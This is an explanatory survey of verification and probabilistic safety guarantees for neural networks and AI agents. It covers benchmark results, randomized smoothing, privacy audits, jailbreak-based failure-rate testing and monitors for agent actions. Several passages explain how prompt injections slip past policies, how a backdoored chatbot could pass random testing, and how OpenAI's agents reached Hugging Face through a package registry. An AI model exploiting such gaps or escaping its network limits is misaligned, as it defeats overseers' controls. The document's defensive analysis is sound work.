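Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, for example 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each, although two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams choose from three machines. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores and one graphics processor, with either 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used the 24-gigabyte machine. A large AI company could use thousands of times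 more computation, but if each additional split doubles the work, a thousand times more computation allows only about ten more splits.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. This prevents a benchmark with a thousand easy queries from determining the overall result.

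In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. One of them, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. But 1,080 of the 2,699 queries came from a single benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 92% of the rest.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 11 teams, 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries, or 94%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 2025 percentage because several of the harder benchmarks had moved up from the extended track. Among the benchmarks that stayed in the regular track, α,β-CROWN made clear progress on one that uses two networks to sort small photographs into 100 classes. It solved 129 of the 200 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026, although some of the gain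 may come from a different selection of photographs.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, was the runner-up in 2026 with 3,108 queries solved. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the methods it combines were already known, so its success suggests that turning published verification methods into a competitive tool no longer takes years of specialised programming.

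The following table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of the 2025 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the right class | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets one of ten conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
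| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small pixel changes | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions respect engineering limits | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |

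The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many of its units can switch between active and inactive within the input set than on its total number of parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier far larger than the few million parameters that Dolcetti and colleagues give as the upper end for these benchmarks, but failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The VGG-16 queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and a small change to a few pixels leaves most units unable to switch.

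These counts are weak evidence of how often verification would succeed on a developer's own network. The team that proposed the photograph benchmark removed queries that simple bound propagation could already prove. For the transformers, it also removed queries for which an attack had found a counterexample. Both choices make the benchmarks harder than a random sample of pictures. On the other hand, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the benchmarks that year, including these two, and the teams could tune their tools to each benchmark.

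### What the proved properties cover

Most of the image properties concern local robustness and allow only small changes to the image. Figures from Ladner and colleagues for six classifiers show how quickly the guarantees shrink as the changes grow. The classifiers' developers had trained them to be easy to verify, which is called certified training. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

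With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel (0.8% of the full range), one of the networks correctly labelled 83.5% of small photographs from just ten classes and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255 (3.1%), a network of the same design labelled only 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The pixel claim allows changes of 2%, which is between these limits, so a developer who wanted a proof for most pictures would probably have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

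Certified accuracy is also only a lower bound on the share of pictures that are safe. For a wider network at the 0.8% limit, certified accuracy was 60.3%, but α,β-CROWN failed to settle another 14.3% of the pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

Local proofs also give limited assurance before deployment, because they may not cover the new pictures a deployed classifier receives. The developer could run the verifier on each new picture, but 1,000 seconds per picture is too slow for a road-sign classifier. Certified accuracy on test pictures estimates how often such a proof would succeed on similar pictures.

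Properties of control networks can cover much more, because these networks have few inputs. One benchmark, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. Its queries cover every state within fixed limits and concern a safety certificate, a network that marks out a set of safe states. A verifier has to show that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraints and that the controller never takes the system out of the set. This is the same pattern as the invariant in the proof about the 100-euro limit, with a neural network in place of the variable `spent`. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

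The quadrotor benchmark proves a similar property, that a controller keeps a flying robot stable. To make the problem easier, it replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs are about that approximation, so someone would still have to bound how far it differs from a real quadrotor.

In other benchmarks, the property to verify is that a network's error stays within limits when it predicts where a record lies in a database, or that a network's forecast of an aircraft part's remaining life changes in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Until a new version was released in 2026, the standard file format couldn't express properties that involve more than one network or several runs of the same network, such as global robustness, which compares two runs.

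### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism computes how much each part of the input should influence the others by multiplying quantities that all depend on the input and passing the results through an exponential function. Bounding a product of two uncertain quantities takes more than the single line that was enough for ReLU, and errors in the bounds grow with each further layer.

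The competition's vision transformers show how much researchers must simplify the problem. The two networks have two and three layers, with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the network's internal values, with a version that is easier to verify. The networks label only about 60% of the photographs correctly, and the properties allow changes of just 1/255 per pixel. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 75 of the 200 queries in 2025 within the limit of 100 seconds each.

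The sentence classifier in the table is a small network with 128 hidden units that takes its input from a language model. Its designers wanted to check, among other things, whether a chatbot recognises when a user asks if it is a robot. They took sentences of this kind and generated variants with the same meaning, some by changing letters or words and others by having a language model rephrase them. A separate language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right class to every point in the box.

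Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but many of them don't correspond to any sentence, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample is a point in the box and may not match anything a user could type. Someone who wants to use the network as a safety filter would therefore still need to connect both the proofs and the counterexamples to actual text.

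Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmarks with a model that writes text, but they cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint in which the team behind the tool NeuralSAT works towards a method for large GPT models. Even with better bounds, a claim about dangerous replies would have no formal postcondition. A verifier could at most prove a substitute, for example that the next word stays the same when someone replaces a word in the prompt with a synonym. For larger networks, randomized smoothing offers a weaker robustness guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

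### Proofs based on understanding the network

All the methods so far treat the weights as numbers to be bounded and ignore what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its task.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a short list. The bounds cover all possible lists but allow some mistakes. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

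The networks had learned to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this by checking that larger numbers get sufficiently more attention than smaller ones, and that the copying works for each number. This requires comparing only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers, far fewer than the number of lists. The proof then has to bound how much the rest of the network could interfere.

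Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds on accuracy, but a more faithful account of how the network worked tightened them. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the account left unexplained. These weights look like random noise, and their effects probably largely cancel out when the network runs. A proof can't rely on that without checking it, so it has to assume the worst case at each step, and the assumed errors add up.

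Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to a different task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), which studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both tasks have an exact right answer for every input and few enough inputs to list in full, so the researchers could check each bound against the true accuracy. A language model's task has neither property, and nobody has explained enough of a large language model's weights for a proof of this kind.

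## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Deterministic verifiers settle a property for certain, but they can't handle most large networks. Researchers therefore often settle for guarantees that include a probability. Two statements about an image classifier show how much these can differ:

- "With 99.9% confidence, no change of up to this size alters the label of this picture."
- "With 95% confidence, the classifier mislabels at most 0.1% of pictures from this source."

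The statement about changes to one picture is a worst-case guarantee that covers every attacker who stays within the size limit. The remaining 0.1% risk comes from random numbers that the developer drew during the check, which the attacker can't influence.

The statement about pictures from a source is a failure-rate bound. It covers pictures that arrive at random, and an attacker is free to look for the ones the classifier gets wrong. If α is the accepted risk of error, the two have these forms:

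worst-case guarantee: Pr[every attack in the class fails] ≥ 1 − α

failure-rate bound: Pr[the failure rate on inputs drawn from D is at most q] ≥ 1 − α

Here D is a fixed probability distribution over inputs. The word "every" appears only in the worst-case guarantee.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g that has a worst-case guarantee. To label a picture x, g does the following:

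1. It makes many copies of x and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. It runs f on each noisy copy.
3. It returns the label that f gave most often.

Let p be the probability that f gives this winning label to a noisy copy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the central theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If p is above 0.5, g gives the same label to every picture within distance

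R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 0.64.

The theorem works because an attacker who moves the picture by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes can't change. The winning label loses the most votes when a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move, separates the copies that get this label from the rest. Its share then falls from p to

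Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other boundary loses more. In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the votes, and its share can't fall to 50% until the move reaches 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on the weights of f, so it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from N noisy copies. As Sun and colleagues explain, the sample gives a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, and the developer uses this bound in the formula. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.993, so the radius is at most 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises that limit only to about 1.9.

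Guaranteeing that 2% changes to each pixel never alter a label requires a large radius. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 0.02 moves the picture a distance of 1.11. To guarantee the label at that distance with σ = 0.5, the winning label must receive almost 99% of the votes. For a picture with 150,528 values, the distance is 7.8, which is too large to guarantee at this noise level.

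More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes pictures harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each picture. Their guarantee holds only within the radius where both networks' answers stay the same, and the two networks' risks of error are added together. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 15.6% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. The second network adds about 60% to the computation.

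Another improvement is to remove the noise before classifying. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that uses an image-generating model to clean each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. The theorem still holds, because the cleaner and the classifier together are just another f. But the cleaner misestimates some of the noise and produces slightly unnatural pictures, so Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on the estimation errors that reduce its accuracy most.

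Certified accuracy is still well below accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly after a program has searched for a harmful change. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified about 65% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports about 85% accuracy under attack at almost the same radius, for a network without certificates. For any one network, the true figure lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The two results come from different networks, so the 20-point gap may reflect attacks that the search missed as well as accuracy lost to noise.

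Some higher certified figures may not be worst-case guarantees. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. It reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At radius 3 the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. The new method tracks the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its results are worst-case guarantees only if the analysis also bounds the error of that approximation.

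For language models, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a worst-case lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe for a whole conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, the simplest bound for k turns is p^k. With p = 0.95, that is only 60% after ten turns. Analyzing how conversations move between topics gives a better bound, about twice as high in one comparison. But the guarantee covers only attacks that make limited changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. A user may exceed that limit just by rephrasing a request.

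### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees a worst-case limit on how much anyone can learn from a trained model about whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

Let M be a training procedure that uses random noise, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

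Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. The term δ allows an additional difference, which developers usually make tiny.

When δ = 0, the definition limits how much an observer's beliefs can change. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a certain person's data was used. Seeing the model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, that factor is about 7.4, so the probability can rise to at most 7.4/8.4, or about 88%.

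The guarantee holds whatever the observer does with the model. Suppose an attacker runs any program on it and gets the answer "yes, her data was used". The models that lead to this answer form a set S, and the definition already limits the probability of every such set. Unlike most guarantees in cryptography, this one holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any single training example can move the weights in one step, then adding enough Gaussian noise to mask a move of that size. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

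This guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be less than everything a person contributed. If someone's data appears in two sequences, ε doubles to 4 and the 88% rises to 98%. The model can still learn and repeat a fact that appears in many sequences. The noise also made the model less capable, and Google compared its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

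Attacks can reveal mistakes in a privacy proof or in the software meant to implement it. An auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without, and uses an attack to guess which models were trained on the record. If the guarantee is correct, the attack's true positive rate is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. An attack that exceeds this bound refutes the guarantee.

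Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Debugging Differential Privacy* on published software with a claimed ε of 0.21. Their attack showed that the true value was at least 2.79, with a chance of error below one in a billion. Ignoring δ, an ε of 0.21 would keep a 50% prior belief from rising above 55%, whereas an ε of 2.79 allows it to reach 94%.

Many proofs assume that each training step uses a fresh random sample of the data, but developers often take a shortcut, shuffling the data once and working through it in order. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited models trained this way and found that they leaked up to four times as much as the reported guarantees allowed. As with any test, an audit that finds no such leak doesn't prove the guarantee.

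### Counting failures on random inputs

A failure-rate bound requires much less than a proof: a source of independent random inputs and a way to recognise failures. Suppose a system fails on a share q of the inputs from a distribution D. The chance that it passes n random trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. To get a 95% upper bound after 3,000 clean trials, we find the value of q for which this chance is 5%:

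(1 − q)^3000 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. When some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method applies the same reasoning to the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the 95% upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. These bounds are exact for any number of trials and don't depend on how the system works inside.

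These guarantees depend on D, the distribution from which the test prompts are drawn. Suppose a chatbot obeys any request containing a secret code and otherwise behaves perfectly. If one prompt in a million from D contains the code, the chatbot has a 99.7% chance of passing all 3,000 random trials. The 0.1% bound on its failure rate is then correct, since the true rate is 0.0001%, but someone who knows the code succeeds on every attempt.

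A bound for D can carry over to another distribution D′ only if D′ doesn't make any input much more likely. If no input is more than m times as likely under D′ as under D, the failure rate under D′ is at most m times q. Someone who always uses the code makes it a million times more likely than it is under D, which raises the bound to 1,000. Failure rates can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't rule out any of them.

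### Failure rates of language models

Language models add a second source of randomness because they usually pick their words at random, so the same prompt may get a different answer each time. Some harmful replies are so rare that ordinary sampling never produces one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound on their probability is then usually zero. It describes a method that steers the model towards harmful replies and still calculates a correct lower bound for the original model.

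*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also samples from an altered model but reweights the results. If the altered model gives a harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. So far the experiments cover only single questions to models that don't reason step by step before answering.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues present C3LLM, a method for testing whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They defined several random procedures for choosing a series of questions. One picks unrelated questions and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another follows links towards the harmful goal when the model answers and away from it when the model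 refuses. They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and procedure, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the harmful information.

For cybercrime, the median 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's failure rate was 72% to 94% when questions were random and some included jailbreaks. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 3% to 21% with the same method but 20% to 47% with the method that reacted to refusals, so the result depends heavily on the chosen distribution of questions. Amazon's Nova Premier had an interval of 0% to 7.1% on some tests. Zero failures in 50 trials gives exactly this interval, so even a perfect model could not have had a lower upper bound with so few trials.

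The method that reacts to refusals follows one fixed rule and picks from a fixed list of questions, so the intervals don't cover an adaptive adversary who writes a new question after each refusal. Any mistakes that GPT-4o makes as a judge also affect the intervals.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that calculates bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply to a given prompt, without sampling replies. The tool builds a tree of possible replies, exploring the most probable ones first and adding up their probabilities. If it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 30% and violations with a total of 15%, the probability of an acceptable reply must be between 30% and 85%, whatever the unexplored replies contain. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is certain to be below 90%.

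The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used 300 random prompts per task. Most prompts had added instructions meant to provoke violations. In the privacy task, a violation was a reply that contained an email address from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. For insecure code, the lower bound was at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama 3.3 70B.

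BEAVER needs the model's exact word probabilities and a fixed rule for recognising violations. Replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens because the tree grows very quickly. Depending on the model, between 120 and 161 of the 300 code prompts stayed undecided. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the final figures can show that a model is dangerous but not that it's safe.

On toxic language, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. This comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage, because the sampling method also had to reach certainty by adding up the probabilities of the replies it had seen. If seven out of ten sampled replies are violations, a binomial bound gives more than 99.99% confidence that the prompt is risky. BEAVER's advantage is that its answer for each prompt has no sampling error.

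In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for defining such distributions. A Lumos program describes scenes or questions as a network of linked elements, draws independent random prompts and calculates the bounds. They used simulated driving scenes to test two models that interpret images, with 200 samples for each condition. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the expected answer in 78% to 88% of scenes in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

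Chaudhary and colleagues consider this a critical safety risk, but the expected answer was always "yes". In one of their examples, the model's answer was not to turn because of poor visibility, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. Their braking results are more worrying, because Llava-1.5-7B's answers about whether the car had to stop were correct in only 19% to 30% of clear-weather scenes, and in one case its answer was to continue towards a barrier.

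They also used Lumos with an earlier version of BEAVER to study leaks of Enron addresses. Qwen-3 4B's chance of revealing an address, averaged over ten prompt distributions, was at least 24% when BEAVER covered all possible replies. When they sampled one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for that chance was 1% to 6%. The description of the system should therefore include the settings that control how the model picks its words.

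### How to tell which kind of guarantee it is

A published guarantee is a failure-rate bound if an attacker could choose anything that is assumed to be random. If the only randomness is the developer's own, such as the noise in smoothing or private training, it can be a worst-case guarantee for the stated class of attacks.

A guarantee called "certified" may be only probabilistic. Wang and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues both use the word for bounds on random prompts, which an attacker can replace with chosen ones. Kaulen and colleagues mention that the verification tool NNV, which normally gives deterministic proofs, has a mode for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

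Moon and Varshney would place C3LLM's results at the distributional level of their ranking, but the ranking has no separate level for a guarantee that covers every attack in a class with 99.9% confidence. If the attacker stays within that class, such a guarantee is much closer to a proof than to a failure rate.

When a model has a certified accuracy of 65%, each certificate covers every small change to one picture, but the 65% is an average over test pictures from one source. An attacker who can choose the picture will start from one of the other 35%.

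## Proving a property of the software around the model

A bound on how often a model fails stops applying once an attacker chooses the inputs. If the harm requires an action, a developer can still get a guarantee against such an attacker by assuming that the model may output anything and proving that the software around it carries out only permitted actions. The proof holds regardless of the model's capabilities, its goals or whose instructions it follows.

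### A policy proved by hand

Suppose an assistant may send mail only to addresses that its user has named. This code handles everything the user types and everything the model outputs:

```
named = {}
for each event:
    if the user types a message m:
        add every email address in m to named
    if the model outputs SendMail(to, body):
        if to is in named: deliver(to, body)
```

The property is that every email goes to an address the user has typed. A suitable invariant is that every address in `named` comes from a message the user typed, and that every email delivered so far went to an address in `named`.

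At the start, `named` is empty and the program has delivered no mail, so the invariant holds. When the user types a message, the code adds only addresses from that message to `named` and removes none, so both parts of the invariant stay true. When the model outputs a request to send mail, the code either delivers it to an address in `named` or does nothing. No other event changes `named` or delivers mail, so the invariant holds throughout the run, and the property follows from it.

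Like the proof of the 100-euro limit, this proof assumes nothing about the values the model supplies, here `to` and `body`. Verification tools commonly do this with a device called "havoc", which lets a value be anything of its type. Moon and Varshney apply it to the model and call the result havoc oracle semantics. A plainer name is arbitrary-output semantics.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney use arbitrary-output semantics to verify an agent framework, the software that passes a model's requests on to tools. They call this containment verification. They start with typed actions, a fixed list of the kinds of request the model can make and the arguments each one takes. They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the call to the model as a method with no body, which may return any action on the list.

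The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract system M contains only what matters for the policy, and the concrete system I describes how the framework actually operates. A step of either system has the form

s —a/e→ s′

In state s, the model's action a causes the external event e and leads to state s′. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect.

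I refines M if there are a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events that meet three conditions:

1. R relates the two initial states.
2. Whenever R relates the current states and I takes a step with action a, M can take a step with the same action so that R relates the new states and Q relates the two events.
3. If the step of M satisfies M's policy Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy Π_I.

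In the mail example, *M* might contain only the set `named` and a record of deliveries, while *I* keeps the addresses in a database. *R* would then require the database to hold exactly the addresses in `named`.

The soundness theorem assumes that M satisfies Π_M for every sequence of actions and that I refines M. It concludes that

for every action sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i: Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).

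To prove this, take any run of I. By condition 1, M has a matching start, and by condition 2, M can match each step of the run using the same actions. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so all of its steps are safe. By condition 3, the run of I is safe too.

The theorem covers only modelled events. It applies to a deployed agent only if every external effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Dafny can't check this condition, because it depends on the machine the framework runs on. The interface also has to be narrow, because a proof that the agent takes only typed actions guarantees very little if one of those actions is "run this shell command".

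Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which a model's output selects the next step in a graph. Their interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules: the agent reads files only in its workspace folder, calls only tools on a list, and stops after a maximum number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny proved every final obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python, and in tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the program recorded only permitted events.

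These results show that such a proof no longer takes months of expert work, at least for a very small framework. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for interfaces with dozens of actions. The proved rules are also weaker than they sound. The file rule requires every path to begin with the workspace's path, but if the workspace is "/work", then "/work/../secrets" satisfies the rule and leads outside the workspace. The rule therefore protects other folders only if other code resolves such paths first. The pipeline also produced one specification that was true only because it placed no constraints on the software.

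### Which policies a monitor can enforce

The mail check is a run-time monitor. It examines each proposed action and the history so far, then allows or blocks the action. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a simple monitor can enforce all safety properties and no others. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes his assumptions about such a monitor, which observes a program, has no information about its future behaviour and can intervene only by stopping it.

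"Safety property" is a technical term here. It means that every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. If P is the set of permitted runs and x₁…xₙ are the first n actions of a run x, then P is a safety property if

for every x ∉ P there is an n such that x₁…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

The mail policy is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, when an email goes to an address the user hasn't named. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" isn't a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later.

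Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the result to agents whose actions are irreversible. The monitor must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that complies. Ray proves this is possible exactly for safety properties where a program can decide whether the history so far is acceptable (leaving aside policies that permit no run at all).

An edit automaton, a more powerful kind of monitor, can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that has to decide immediately can't, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and blocking the payment may disrupt a run that would have complied. A developer could instead require the confirmation to come before the payment, but that rule, though a safety property, is a different policy.

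*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out that a monitor is also limited by what it can control and observe. The mail assistant's monitor can block outgoing mail, but it can't stop an attacker from sending mail to the user. Ray's example is an assistant that must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. A monitor can check the recipient against a list, but it needs a fallible judge to recognise personal data. It can enforce a daily limit on transfers without such a judge, because the recorded state contains everything it needs.

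### Analysing access rules and networks

An agent's permissions may consist of many rules that interact in ways nobody intended. Automated policy analysis translates the rules into a formula and looks for a request that violates a stated requirement. It uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

Suppose the current policy allows a payment of a euros to recipient r if a is at most 100 and r is Ann or Bob. Someone proposes the new rule "a is at most 50, or r is Ann". To check whether the new rule allows anything the old one forbade, the tool asks the solver for a request that satisfies

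(a ≤ 50 or r = Ann) and not (a ≤ 100 and r ∈ {Ann, Bob}).

The solver might return a counterexample, such as a payment of 10 euros to Carl. If it instead showed that no counterexample exists, that would prove the property for every amount and recipient.

The Progent system checks an agent's tool calls against rules of this kind and uses a solver to check changes to those rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that, without someone's approval, a change can only reduce what the agent may do. The paper also cites Progent's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

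Some policy languages are too expressive for this kind of analysis. Ray shows that if policies can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine for every such policy whether it is trivial. For a restricted language that can still set spending limits and withdraw permissions, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time.

Network reachability analysis finds which machines an agent could contact through any chain of permitted connections. It starts with a set containing only the agent's machine and repeatedly adds every machine that a member of the set may connect to. When the set stops growing, the agent cannot reach any machine outside it, whatever the machines inside it do. Firewall rules depend on each packet's addresses, ports and protocol. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol, these fields take up 104 bits. That allows 2^104 combinations,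 too many to check one by one, so an analysis has to work with sets of packets, such as "everything sent to port 443".

The result depends on what the analysis assumes about each machine. An analysis that assumed a package registry only delivers software would have missed the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face, but one that assumed the registry could send anything its network rules permitted would have found it.

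### What the mail proof leaves open

The mail policy doesn't fully capture what its user wants. If the user types "never write to eve@example.com", the code adds Eve's address to `named`. It also adds any address in text the user pastes from a web page. If the user has named both an accountant and a journalist, the model can send the accounts to the journalist. The code could ask the user to confirm each address, but that would give the user more work.

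Fixed lists of recipients also block legitimate actions. In a small test with 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that a list of known payees reduced task completion when there was no attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. Both models in the test resisted every attack without the list.

The biggest gap is the body of the email. The proof holds whatever the body says, so it doesn't rule out any text. An injected instruction can make the assistant send the user's manager a false account of a meeting, or send a named colleague a link to a malicious site, without violating the policy.

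*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested how often attacks fit within permitted actions. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly instead of trying to trick a model into making it, which comes close to assuming that the model could output anything. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, 18 attacks succeeded despite the enforcement. In 14 of them, the attacker's call was the same type of action as the user's own task, such as changing a scheduled payment, so a rule about types of action couldn't block one and allow the other.

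Singh and Srinivasa studied an agent that uploads a status report to an approved service. An injected instruction told it to send a secret to the same service. When a sandbox cut the agent off from the network, no attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger set of tasks. When a trusted program outside the sandbox delivered approved requests, the uploads worked again, but the attack also succeeded. A filter that blocked complete lines from the secret file missed attacks that sent only the secret value.

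In a handful of runs, a rule that allowed only one exact text blocked the attacks but also rejected legitimate reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting accepted the reports and still blocked the attacks. A developer can therefore protect content in the same way as a destination if the required content can be formally specified. This works for a status report with a fixed form, but not for an ordinary email.

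### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

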